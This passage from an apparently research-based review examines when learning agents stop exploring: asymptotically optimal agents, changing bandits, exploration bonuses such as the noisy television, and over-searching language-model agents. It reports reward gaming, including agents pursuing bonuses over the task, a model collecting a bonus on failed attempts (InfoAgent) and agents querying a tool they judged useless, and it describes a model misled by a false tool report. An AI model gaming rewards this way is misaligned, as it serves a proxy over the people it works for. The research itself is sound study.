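If the agent in Cohen and colleagues' example used these weights, then after a failure at step *f*, one more try would beat giving up for good at any step later than 2*f* + 3. After a failure at step 10, another try becomes worth making at step 24 and, if each try fails, again at steps 52 and 108. An agent that tried at each of these moments would make 16 more attempts by step one million. The ideal agent never gives up for good, because another try eventually becomes better than never trying again.

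A growing horizon does not keep AIXI exploring in Orseau's environment, because the detour grows with the effective horizon and takes up almost all of it.

### Agents that explore for ever

Some theorists would rather guarantee that an agent eventually finds the best behaviour. They call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its value approaches the best value achievable from its current situation. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the shortfall to shrink to zero with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only the average shortfall over time to shrink to zero, so the agent can still make serious errors as long as they become rare.

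Designers can achieve both by adding exploration to a Bayesian agent. BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter designed and Leike revised, is weakly optimal. Inq is strongly optimal. It comes from Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. Both measure how much a stretch of experience *h′* would change the agent's beliefs after a history *h*:

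$$\text{IG}(h'\mid h)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu\mid hh')\,\log\frac{w(\nu\mid hh')}{w(\nu\mid h)}$$

Here *w*(ν | *h*) is the probability the agent gives to environment ν after history *h*. The information gain is zero if the experience leaves every probability unchanged.

BayesExp normally acts to maximise expected reward. When the information it expects to gain from a period of exploration exceeds a threshold, which falls over time, it explores for the whole period. At each step, Inq explores with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain. It considers exploratory "expeditions" of every length, takes long ones less often, and can abandon one at any step.

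Both agents explore less and less because their priors have finite entropy. Entropy measures the total uncertainty in a set of probabilities, and it can be finite even when the number of possibilities is infinite. In the two-action example, the prior over infinitely many worlds has an entropy of only about 2.5 bits, slightly more than the uncertainty in a choice among five equally likely options. An agent can't expect to learn more than that in total about which world it is in, so it should expect to make at most 25 separate explorations that are each expected to yield at least 0.1 bits. As the remaining information runs out, the probability that Inq explores falls to zero.

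But neither agent can ever stop exploring for good. Cohen and colleagues prove this in their 2020 paper under the No Heaven assumption, that no behaviour in the true environment brings almost maximal reward for ever. Suppose a strongly optimal agent tried something only ten times, though it had endless opportunities to try it again. There is a computable environment exactly like the true one except that the eleventh try brings maximal reward for ever. The agent would never notice the difference, and in that environment its value would stay well below the best possible. That contradicts strong optimality, so the agent must try again. The same reasoning applies to every computable course of action, of any finite length, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma.

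If a course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying an agent each time, the chance of destruction is at least 63% after 100 tries and over 99.99% after 1,000. Over an endless life, destruction is certain unless the agent loses access to every such course of action. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a strongly optimal agent will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning no longer able to cause its own destruction. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose many other abilities to reach that state, since so many ordinary abilities can be misused. They prove a slightly weaker version for weakly optimal agents. A ruined agent can still count as optimal because the guarantee compares it only with what is possible from its current position.

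One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never be sure and might be missing a great deal. An asymptotically optimal agent with the same uncertainty would have to jump to find out.

Without the No Heaven assumption, people might decide to give an agent maximal reward forever, and an agent that recognised this could safely stop exploring. But Cohen and colleagues note that the known asymptotically optimal agents, including BayesExp and Inq, would keep trying everything even then.

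They offer an alternative called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a trusted mentor, such as a human expert. Mentee is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn more from doing so, and the probability that it defers falls to zero over time. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, provided its effective horizon stays bounded, but it is not guaranteed to find the best possible behaviour.

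### What it means to stop exploring

The lemma seems to conflict with Lattimore and Hutter, who write that a strongly optimal agent "must eventually stop exploring". They say a weakly optimal agent may explore forever, but less and less often. They were discussing deterministic agents, which always do the same thing after the same history, and they proved that no such agent can be strongly optimal across all deterministic computable environments.

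In the proof's first environment, one action always gives a reward of 1/2 and the other gives none. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of the worse action, because each run would bring its value clearly below 1/2. But in a second environment, one such run unlocks a reward of 1 for ever if the agent makes it after the point where it would have given them up. The agent never finds this reward, so its value stays at least 1/4 too low. Strong optimality therefore requires the agent to stop exploring in the first environment and continue in the second.

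A randomised agent can satisfy both demands. If a single exploratory step earns 0 instead of 1/2 and the discount factor is 0.9, a deterministic agent's value drops by 0.05 each time it takes such a step. However rare these steps become, the shortfall of a deterministic agent that keeps exploring never settles at zero. An agent that instead explores at step *t* with probability 1/*t* has an expected shortfall of only about 0.0005 at step 1,000, before it makes its random choice, and this continues to shrink. Yet it never stops exploring, and on average it explores about 7 times in its first thousand steps, 14 times in its first million and 21 times in its first billion.

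Cohen and colleagues (2019) use the same 1/*t* example to explain why randomness helps. The example also explains why Inq decides at every step whether to continue an expedition. If an agent committed itself to long expeditions, its value would drop sharply each time it began one.

A 1/*t* schedule would not be enough in every environment. Suppose something interesting is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent's chances of exploring at those steps add up to 1, so on average it would see the event about once in its life. Inq bases its schedule on what it expects to learn, so it does not have this weakness.

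Inq stops exploring in Lattimore and Hutter's sense, because the probability that it explores tends to zero, but it never stops in the ordinary sense. Similarly, the agents with noisy probes explored more in total but spent a shrinking share of their lives exploring.

Training on many tasks pushes an agent towards Bayes-optimal behaviour, so if it works well, it should produce an agent that gives up when another try is no longer worth making. Agents that try everything need extra exploration, which their designers add to meet a different standard. Leike and Hutter observe that this standard demands excessive exploration, since BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. To Cohen and colleagues, AIXI's decision to stop exploring seems reasonable by comparison.

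### Worlds that keep changing

In the two-action example, the agent gives up on action 1 because it thinks that action is unlikely to start giving rewards. If the agent knows that its options often change, checking on them becomes more attractive. In *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) state the common view that the conflict between exploration and exploitation can never be fully resolved when rewards change, so the agent always needs to explore.

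Consider a bandit arm whose average payout drifts at random. At each step it moves up or down by a random amount with mean 0 and variance 0.01, and individual payouts vary around the average with variance 1. Let *M* be the agent's uncertainty about the average, measured as a variance, just before a pull. The payout reduces this to *M*/(*M* + 1), and the drift then adds 0.01. If the agent keeps pulling the arm, its uncertainty settles where the two effects balance:

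$$M=\frac{M}{M+1}+0.01,\qquad\text{so}\qquad M^2=0.01M+0.01\quad\text{and}\quad M\approx 0.105.$$

If the average did not drift, the variance would fall to about 0.01 after 100 pulls and 0.0001 after 10,000. With drift, it never falls below about 0.095, even right after a pull, because old payouts become less relevant and the agent's estimate depends mostly on the last ten or so.

The variance of the agent's estimate for an arm it isn't pulling grows by 0.01 per step. Suppose two such arms each have a variance of 0.105, and one looks better by 1. The chance that the other is really better is about 1.5%. If the agent then pulls only the better-looking arm, and its estimate of that arm stays the same, the chance that the neglected arm is better rises to 18% after 100 steps and 38% after 1,000. An agent with plenty of time left should eventually go back and check. In the earlier bandit with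 fixed payouts, the agent that abandoned the new arm never had a reason to return.

An agent that has stopped exploring may respond quickly when the arm it is using gets worse, because its payouts fall. But it may still miss every improvement in the arms it has abandoned, since it no longer observes their payouts. Orseau's second environment creates this problem by improving only the option that the agent no longer takes.

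Barendregt, Gold and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments*, studied renewed uncertainty in simulated foraging. The forager decides which of two patches is more likely to provide food. It also decides how many noisy observations to make before choosing, and each one uses up some of its limited time. After each choice, the better patch switches with a fixed probability. If that probability is 10%, even a forager that was certain which patch was better starts the next choice only 90% sure. If it is 50%, the forager starts again from even odds.

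The foragers in this model are ideal learners that follow the best strategy the researchers could calculate, not trained networks. Their behaviour comes in bursts of observation and bursts of choices. A forager that maximises food and one that maximises information shift between exploration and exploitation in similar ways as conditions change, so this pattern doesn't reveal which of the two an agent is maximising. Exploration can stop and restart many times in a changing world, because each change gives the forager something new to find out.

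### When information goes stale

Change can also make exploration pointless, because information is worth less if it will soon be out of date. To see how these effects combine, we can return to the agent that faces either task A or task B and has a perfect probe. As before, the right action earns 1 and the agent learns nothing from acting. But now the task switches between A and B with probability ε after each turn, and the agent has unlimited turns.

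After *k* turns, the answer from a probe is still correct with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^*k*. An agent that guesses is right half the time, so the total benefit of one probe over all later turns is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\tfrac12(1-2\varepsilon)^k=\frac{1-2\varepsilon}{4\varepsilon}.$$

A probe loses the ½ that a guess would have earned on that turn, and its benefit exceeds this loss only if ε is below 1/4. An ideal agent therefore never probes if the task switches more often than once every four turns on average, even though it never knows which task it faces.

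For slower changes, the agent should probe, act on the answer for a while and then probe again. The table gives the interval between probes that earns the most reward per turn.

| Chance of a switch per turn (ε) | Average turns between switches | Best interval between probes | Share of turns spent probing | Average reward per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never switches | one probe only | 0% | 1.00 |
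| 0.001 | 1,000 | 46 turns | 2.2% | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 16 turns | 6.3% | 0.87 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 8 turns | 12.5% | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6 turns | 16.7% | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 6 turns | 16.7% | 0.53 |
| 0.24 | 4.2 | 8 turns | 12.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.25 or more | 4 or fewer | never probes | 0% | 0.50 |

As the world goes from perfectly stable to chaotic, the share of turns spent probing rises from zero to about a sixth and then falls back to zero. An agent ends up not exploring in a stable world because it knows the answer, and in a chaotic one because no answer lasts long enough to be useful. Change renews uncertainty, but it doesn't always create a need to explore.

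Whether exploration continues also depends on how the arms change. The drifting arm above follows a random walk, so its average isn't pulled back to where it started, and the agent's best estimate of its future value is its present value. What the agent learns therefore stays useful for a long time. Now suppose the average also moves a tenth of the way back to a known long-run level at each step. If the agent discovers a departure from that level today, only 12% of it will remain after 20 steps. The agent's uncertainty about a neglected arm also levels off at a variance of about 0.053, so even after a thousand steps it has little reason to check an arm whose long-run level is clearly worse.

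Liu, Van Roy and Xu argue that Thompson sampling explores too much in nonstationary bandits because it ignores how soon information will lose its usefulness. In an extreme case, one arm always pays 0.6, and the other arm's average is redrawn at every step, uniformly between 0 and 1. Pulling the second arm reveals nothing about its next average, so an ideal learner never pulls it. A Thompson sampler draws a random value for the second arm and pulls it whenever that value is above 0.6. It does this on 40% of steps forever, losing an average of 0.1 each time. An observer might think it is always seeking information, but its method doesn't take the information's value into account.

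### Trained agents in changing bandits

Training could teach an agent any of these patterns. If tasks never change within a lifetime, returning to an abandoned option earns no extra reward, so training doesn't favor it. If tasks sometimes change, training favors rechecking abandoned options as often as the typical rate of change makes worthwhile.

There is some evidence that trained networks adapt to how quickly payout odds change. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues followed their work on the eleven-arm bandit with *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), which includes a bandit with stable and volatile periods. Their recurrent network relied more on recent payouts when the odds were changing quickly, much as people do. Because its weights were fixed, it must have tracked this volatility in its hidden state.

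This result measures how quickly the network learned from its payouts, not how much it explored. If one arm's odds rise whenever the other's fall, an agent can follow every change from the payouts of the arm it already prefers. Testing whether an agent explores more when the world changes would require arms that change independently and a count of how often the agent returns to the arm it had abandoned.

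The Llama agent that Rentschler and Roberts trained on a three-armed bandit faced something closer to this, because its task changed with a fixed probability after each episode. But its scores don't show how often it probed, so the probes would have to be counted. The table of switching tasks suggests that if an agent has learned the value of information, it should probe more as change speeds up, then less, and finally stop when the answers go out of date too soon to use. If it simply responds to uncertainty, it should keep probing, because its uncertainty never goes away in the fastest-changing tasks.

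## When information is rewarded for its own sake

In the experiments described so far, information was usually useful to an agent only if it led to more task reward later. When task reward is so rare that an agent almost never finds it by chance, designers often pay the agent for the information itself. If the task gives a reward *e_t* at step *t*, the agent trains on

$$r_t = e_t + i_t$$

where *i_t* is the exploration bonus. How long such an agent explores depends largely on whether the bonus runs out.

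### Bonuses that shrink and bonuses that don't

A count-based bonus falls each time the agent returns to the same situation. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) mentions 1/*n* and 1/√*n* as common choices, where *n* is the number of visits. With a prediction-error bonus, the agent trains a model to predict what will happen next, and the bonus grows with the model's error. An information-gain bonus rewards the agent for how much an observation changes its beliefs, the same quantity that guides Inq's exploration.

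Suppose a room contains only a fair coin, which has nothing to do with the task. The agent initially considers every bias equally likely. Each toss reduces its task reward by 0.05.

| Bonus | First toss | Hundredth toss | Tosses before the bonus falls below the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count, 1/√*n* | 1 | 0.1 | 400 |
| Count, 1/*n* | 1 | 0.01 | 20 |
| Information gain, in bits | 0.28 | 0.007 | about 12 |
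| Squared prediction error | 0.25 | 0.25 | never |

An agent that watches tosses of a fair coin soon learns that the coin is fair, and further tosses hardly change its beliefs. But it still can't predict each toss better than chance, so its prediction error stays the same.

An agent rewarded for information gain may also never run out of things to learn. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) describes a "curse of curiosity", in which an agent that tries to learn everything about its environment may spend its whole life collecting irrelevant facts, because the number of bits needed to identify an environment is typically intractably large or even infinite. Count-based bonuses have the same weakness because they fade only if the world runs out of new things. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a television with infinitely many channels, where every channel is new and none is useful.

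### The noisy television

In the best-known thought experiment about exploration bonuses, the agent's environment contains a screen showing random images. An agent rewarded for prediction error can't learn to predict the next image, so its bonus doesn't shrink as it watches. If the bonus is its only reward, it will watch forever. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives a more natural example of moving leaves, whose motion would always surprise an agent even though it doesn't matter to the agent.

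Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested the effect of the television in a maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Without a bonus, it never found the goal. With a prediction-error bonus, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. When the researchers added the television and an action that changed the channel, learning became drastically slower, but after long enough training, agents sometimes still reached the goal consistently. Some agents therefore did not stay at the television for ever, presumably because the goal also offered reward.

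The same thing can happen by accident. Burda and colleagues made the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* randomly repeat the agent's previous action. An agent with a prediction-error bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because it couldn't predict whether one more step would take it across the boundary. It scored 400 on average, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus. In *Venture*, though, the bonus raised the score from 0 to 1,712.

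*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes rewarding a fall in prediction error over time as one of the earliest ways to keep agents from seeking out noise. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares bonuses in a 30-by-30 grid where half the cells show random patterns. One of two bonuses that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 left the agent's model with an average error of 7.1 on the predictable half, about the same as the unavoidable error of 7.07 on the random half. The other reduced the error on the predictable half to 2.9. We would expect these results if the first bonus rewards error and the second rewards improvement.

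Another remedy, used in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, is to predict only features that the agent's actions can influence. This stops rewarding the agent for watching leaves move unpredictably, but it can still reward the agent for switching between unpredictable channels on a television with a remote control.

Burda and colleagues' remedy, random network distillation, trains one network to copy the output of another whose random weights never change. The bonus is the copying error for the current observation. The fixed network's output has no randomness, so the error can shrink with practice. Agents trained with this bonus had an average score of 8,152 in *Montezuma's Revenge*. It is hard to say how quickly the bonus shrinks, since this depends on the details of how the copying network learns, according to *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025).

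An agent can keep pursuing an exploration bonus after it has finished with the task, even if the bonus fades with experience. Once Burda and colleagues' agents had collected all the rewards they could reliably get, they often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or walked between laser gates. The researchers suggest that the bonus for such dangerous situations remains high because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

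A bonus can also produce goals that nobody intended. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on the bonus alone, with no game score and no signal that a game had ended. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. Staying alive led to more surprises.

### The bonus as a substitute for value

Many common algorithms, like the one in the caterpillar example, undervalue information. Lidayan and colleagues explain that a bonus can correct this by rewarding the agent immediately for information that will be useful later, but that it misleads the agent when it differs from the information's real value. Watching random images, for example, produces a large prediction error, but the information has no value because nothing on the screen helps the agent earn reward.

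Lidayan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to bonuses for predictability. These make sense for a driverless car because it should keep away from erratic drivers. But if the car also counts flashing advertisements as surprises, it will avoid Times Square unnecessarily.

Their solution is to pay for changes in a potential φ, a number that measures how desirable the agent's situation is, including what it knows. If *h_t* is the agent's history at step *t*, the payment for the next step is

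$$F=\gamma\,\varphi(h_{t+1})-\varphi(h_t).$$

Over an endless lifetime, the discounted payments add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\big[\gamma\,\varphi(h_{t+1})-\varphi(h_t)\big]=-\varphi(h_0),$$

provided the potential stays bounded. Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The agent can't change its starting potential, so the payments shift the total for every policy by the same amount. Whichever policy was best without them is still best.

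Suppose the potential is 10 in the television room and 0 everywhere else, and γ is 0.95. Entering the room gives a reward of 0.95 × 10 − 0 = 9.5, and each further step there gives 0.95 × 10 − 10 = −0.5. If the agent stays forever, the later rewards have a discounted total of −9.5. If it leaves on the next step, it receives −10, which is also −9.5 after discounting. In both cases, the agent gains nothing overall.

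Lidayan and colleagues also prove that for any bonus without this form, there is some environment in which an agent that maximises task reward plus bonus performs worse on the task than it could have. The guarantee covers only the best policy, so training might still fail to find it.

Lidayan and colleagues tested their method on a bandit with two arms, one giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. They trained a recurrent network on many such bandits, with ten pulls in each. Choosing at random gives a regret of 4, and always choosing the better arm gives 0. Without a bonus, the network at first explored too much and gradually learned to explore less. They then set the potential to the number of times the agent had pulled the first arm that gave a reward. With this bonus, the network reached low regret sooner and still converged to the optimal strategy.

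When the bonus directly rewarded the number of pulls, the network learned to stick too closely to the first winning arm and never reached optimal regret. An arm that gives a reward on the first pull still has a 10% chance of being the worse one. After two subsequent failures, it is nine times as likely to be the worse arm as the better one, but the direct bonus rewards the agent for staying.

An ordinary agent learning a single task needs a further condition, because the potential depends on its training history. Lidayan and colleagues prove that the bonus eventually stops distorting the agent's policy if the potential never decreases and has an upper limit. The increases in such a potential must shrink toward zero, so the incentive disappears. The researchers demonstrate this with 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10 while the rest give nothing. When the potential is the number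 of different levers tried, the agent explores and then settles on the rewarding lever.

Another agent received a bonus of 10 times the entropy of its last ten pulls, which rewards variety. It kept switching between the rewarded lever and others. If we measure entropy with natural logarithms, pulling the rewarded lever every time earns 10 per step, while cycling through ten levers that include it earns an average of 1 in real reward and 23 in bonus per step.

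The Mountain Car experiment by Lidayan and colleagues shows how easily a plausible bonus can go wrong. A car in a valley has to drive up one slope to build enough speed to reach a flag on the other. It loses 1 point per step, and each attempt ends at the flag or after 200 steps. The researchers tried three bonuses, with ten training runs for each.

| Bonus | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Current distance from the bottom of the valley | 4 | The car learns to avoid the flag |
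| Change in a potential based on current distance | 10 | Optimal policy preserved, but learning no faster |
| Change in a potential based on the greatest distance so far | 10 | The car reaches the flag sooner and keeps doing so |

With the direct bonus, the car gains more reward than it loses on every step more than 0.25 from the bottom, since 4 × 0.25 = 1. Reaching the flag ends these gains. The car's greatest distance from the bottom so far never decreases and can't exceed the width of the track, so it meets both conditions.

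Lidayan and colleagues also built a small noisy-TV environment with eight positions in a row and a reward at the far end. At two positions near the start, an action called "watch TV" moved the agent to one of the two at random, so the agent's model predicted the wrong position half the time. At the lowest bonus scale that reliably trapped the agent, watching gave it an average bonus of 1 per step indefinitely. They then replaced the bonus with two potentials. One was the error of a fixed model on the current position, and the other was the best accuracy the agent's own model had reached so far on a fixed set of movements. With these, the agent wasn't trapped, and it found the reward sooner than it did without a bonus.

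### A reward function learned over many lifetimes

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) train a recurrent network to serve as the agent's reward function. The network receives the agent's whole history and outputs a reward at each step. In each lifetime, a new agent starts with random weights and learns from these rewards instead of the task reward. The outer loop adjusts the reward network so that agents collect more task reward over their lifetimes. Only the reward network carries over to the next lifetime.

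One of their tasks, Empty Rooms, has four rooms and one invisible goal, which moves to a random square at the start of each lifetime. A lifetime has 200 episodes, each ending at the goal or after 100 steps. Until the agent found the goal, the learned reward encouraged it to visit new places. After that, it encouraged the agent to return to the goal without exploring further. The count-based and prediction-error bonuses kept encouraging exploration after the goal was found, which made the agent worse at returning there.

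Agents with the learned reward also improved faster than agents with task reward alone or with the count-based bonus. This comparison is less informative because the learned reward, unlike the fixed bonuses, contained knowledge from many earlier lifetimes, including the fact that there is only one goal. When Zheng and colleagues gave the reward network only the current step, it performed much worse, since it could no longer tell whether the agent had already found the goal.

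In another task, the agent chooses among three objects over a lifetime of 50 episodes. In each lifetime, A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward led the agent to try A and C, then return to the better one. It discouraged visits to B from the start, although B's exact value was also unknown. B can never be worth more than C, so learning its value is useless, and visiting it usually loses reward. A general preference for resolving uncertainty would have favoured visiting B.

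Zheng and colleagues also tested a changing task, in which they swapped the values of A (1) and C (−1) every 250 episodes in a lifetime of 1,000. Agents with the learned reward recovered faster after a swap than agents with the other rewards. A few episodes before a swap, the learned reward began to penalise the agent for choosing the best object, which made its choices more varied. The reward network had apparently learned when the swaps happened. It might have applied the same penalty at that point even if no swap had followed, and we don't know how it would respond to unpredictable changes.

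### A conditional rule or a standing taste

An agent trained on many tasks could learn to seek information only when it is likely to improve later choices, or it could learn a general preference for information, whether or not it is useful. Training can favor the first over the second only if collecting useless information reduces reward in some tasks. Training on those tasks weakens the general preference. Object B and the two-armed bandit are examples, and training removed useless exploration in both.

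A rule of seeking information only when it is useful and a standing taste for information earn the same reward if information was useful in every training task, or if gathering useless information didn't reduce the reward. The conditional rule is therefore more likely when gathering useless information did reduce the reward, and we should be less confident in other cases. If the designers also add an information bonus that never fades, they reward the standing taste directly. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that persistent bonuses may bias trained policies away from the best solution, and recommends bonuses that fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings.

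The two make different predictions when we offer the agent a probe that reveals something new but irrelevant. An agent with the conditional rule won't accept even a small penalty for using it, however long its lifetime. An agent with a standing taste will use it until the penalty exceeds the strength of the taste or the novelty wears off. We could therefore measure the taste by raising the penalty until the agent stops probing. A probe with no penalty is a poor test, because Good's theorem allows an ideal learner to use it or ignore it.

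People seem to have something like a lasting taste for information. Bennett and colleagues (2016) found that people would give up money to learn a lottery result early, even though knowing it could not change the result or their actions. The researchers attributed this to a dislike of prolonged uncertainty. People also respond to whether information is useful. *Bayes-Adaptive Information Gathering* (Lidayan and Acerbi, 2025) used a task in which some sources of information were more likely than others to lead to later rewards. In preliminary results, a model in which people estimate the value of information predicted their choices better than models in which they seek it for its own sake. A person can value information both for its own sake and for its usefulness, and a trained agent could too.

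### Paying language models for information

Researchers now reward language models for gathering information while training them to search the web or question a user. The reward can shrink within a task, as the model finds the answer, or over the course of training.

*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) rewards the model at each turn for how much its belief has changed, in addition to rewarding the final outcome. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) explains why rewards like this are limited in theory. The gains from successive steps add up to the total fall in uncertainty, so a model can't earn more by gathering the same information again. However, the reward the paper uses in training differs from this theoretical quantity.

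Suppose three searches raise a model's confidence in the correct answer from 20% to 50%, then to 80% and 95%, and the reward for each search is the increase in the natural logarithm of that confidence. The rewards are 0.92, 0.47 and 0.17. All further searches together can add at most 0.05.

Such a bonus still makes the model search for longer than the task requires, because it rewards greater certainty at the end of the task. Suppose a correct answer gives a reward of 1 and each search carries a penalty of 0.05. If one more search would raise the model's confidence from 95% to 99%, it adds only 0.04 to the expected task reward, so the model should answer. A bonus with a weight of 0.5 adds another 0.02, which brings the total to 0.06 and makes the search worthwhile. Lidayan and colleagues avoided this problem in their bandit experiment by setting the potential to zero at the final step.

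*IG-Search* (2026) rewards each search according to how much the retrieved documents raise the model's confidence in the correct answer, compared with randomly chosen documents. When the model already knows the answer, neither set of documents should change its confidence much, so the reward should be close to zero. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) trains a model to question a user. It rewards each new piece of information, up to a limit, and subtracts a penalty for each turn. A question that reveals nothing new earns no immediate reward and still incurs the penalty, but the reward also counts what a question makes possible later.

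Some methods penalise useless steps or account for what the model currently knows. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a penalty for observations that add nothing to the agent's knowledge. *ECHO* (2026) credits each action according to the model's belief at the time as well as the final outcome. This is close to training a conditional rule directly, because the best action depends on what the model already knows.

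By contrast, *SIGHT* (2026) adds 0.1 to the reward if the model searched at all and its answer was at least partly right. This bonus doesn't depend on whether the search was needed, so a model that already knew the answer gets a higher reward by searching first. The bonus is the same for one search as for ten, so it encourages an unnecessary first search but not repeated ones.

Several methods reduce the bonus as training goes on. *CDE* (2025) rewards a model for responses that surprise it, but limits the bonus to a fraction of the task reward and typically lowers its weight over training. *Count Counts* (2025) warns that dense bonuses can encourage aimless exploration, so it keeps only the strongest ones and gradually shrinks them. However, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a review, reports that most current methods use fixed settings, which may not suit other tasks or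 later stages of training.

A bonus can also raise the training reward without improving the model. *InfoAgent* (2025) describes adding a bonus for recalling the right information during a search. At a weight of 0.9, the training reward was about 0.2 higher than without the bonus, partly because the model collected the bonus on failed attempts. The model's final performance did not improve.

Once training ends, the model no longer receives these information rewards, but it keeps the habits they reinforced. An information reward that fades within each task gives the model practice at stopping when there is little left to learn. If the reward shrinks only over the course of training, the model may still search too much, unless the task reward in the later stages penalizes unnecessary searching enough to train the habit away.

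## Whether language-model agents stop searching once they know enough

A language model keeps the search habits it learned in training. To find out whether these include stopping once it knows enough, researchers study language-model agents. At each step, an agent either calls a tool, such as a search engine or a file viewer, or gives its final answer. Each call is a probe, worth making only if the expected improvement in the answer justifies the resources used. Nobody can calculate this exactly for an open-ended question, so researchers interrupt the agent, make it answer with the information it has, and check whether later calls would have led to a better answer.

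### Calls that don't change the answer

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, raised the cap on how many searches OpenAI's o4-mini could make per question from 0 to 19. Half of their 1,188 questions were unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup. On the answerable questions, accuracy jumped with the first search, peaked at around seven and then levelled off, while the cost per correct response kept rising. On the unanswerable ones, raising the cap made the model less likely to say that it couldn't answer.

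Xie and colleagues also found that raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled its cost per correct response, while its accuracy on answerable questions went from 74.1% to 74.6%. Unanswerable questions are a hard test of whether an agent knows when to stop, because no search result will settle them. The agent has to recognise that the question is faulty or infer from repeated failure that there is nothing to find.

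In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested agents that answered questions about images and could use tools to read text, detect objects or crop the picture. The researchers asked the agent for its best answer before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. Only 11.8% of calls turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 9.9% turned a right answer into a wrong one, a net gain of about one correct answer per 53 calls. The other 78.3% had no immediate effect on whether the answer was right.

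Good's theorem doesn't guarantee that free evidence is harmless to these agents, because it assumes that they update by Bayes' rule. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues showed the model pictures of objects along with a false tool report that the object was absent. The model's probability of saying it could see the object fell from 0.99 to 0.14. A prompt telling it to distrust reports that contradicted the picture raised this only to 0.46.

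The 78.3% figure overstates the waste, because a call that doesn't change the current answer can still prepare for a useful later one. ToolGate, a small classifier that decides whether to allow each call the agent proposes, provides better evidence. It cut the average number of calls per question from 2.73 to 1.02 without lowering average accuracy. More than 60% of the calls were therefore dispensable, although a separate program had to identify them.

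### A search tool that has stopped working

An agent may search for too long because it misjudges its results, or it may judge them correctly and carry on anyway. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, separated these possibilities by making the search tool fail. Their agents answered questions that each required two facts from a collection of ten paragraphs, and had eight actions per question, including the answer. When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from another question's collection. It either failed throughout, recovered after one, two or three failures, failed from the third result onward, or never failed. An agent would therefore do badly if it always gave up at the first bad result or if it never gave up.

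The researchers used a copy of the conversation to ask the model whether each result had been useful, so the question couldn't affect what the agent did next. Every model whose judgements they recorded called 97–100% of the failing tool's results useless. Yet after five such judgements in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one unprompted. When the researchers made it answer at that point, largely from what it remembered from training, it got 114 right.

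This tests whether agents leave a useless source, which differs from stopping once they have the answer. The initial prompt also left out the eight-action limit and the rule that an unanswered question would count as wrong. Those omissions made it more reasonable to keep searching than it looks, so Zhang and colleagues added the missing information one piece at a time.

To find out what made an agent stop, they compared pairs of histories of equal length. In the first, the agent had judged every result useless. In the second, it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. An agent that adds up its own judgements should be more likely to answer after the first history, so the difference in probability (first minus second) should be positive. An agent that only counts steps should be equally likely to answer after either. The difference can also be negative, since an agent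 with one useful result has more to answer with.

| What the agent gets | Difference, Qwen3-8B | Success, Qwen3-8B | Difference, Qwen3-32B | Success, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | −0.06 | 45% | −0.07 | 51% |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.32 | 42% | +0.01 | 52% |
| Permission, a stated limit and a countdown | −0.20 | 46% | 0.00 | 58% |
| Permission and a rule in words: answer after five useless results | −0.18 | 44% | +0.08 | 53% |
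| The stated limit plus a price per call | −0.19 | 46% | +0.09 | 58% |
| The same five-result rule, enforced by the program running the agent | +0.33 | 47% | +0.33 | 57% |

The two models are open and have about 8 and 32 billion parameters. Only enforcement gave a large positive difference, which was guaranteed because the program removes every action except answering. For the 32-billion-parameter model, stating the limit gave as high a success rate as enforcing the rule, so success alone wouldn't show whether an agent stops because of the evidence or because of the limit.

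When Zhang and colleagues raised the limit from eight actions to sixteen, the three smallest models typically answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth when a tool was broken. They made roughly twice as many calls but answered no more questions correctly. Under the enforced rule, the typical answering point stayed the same.

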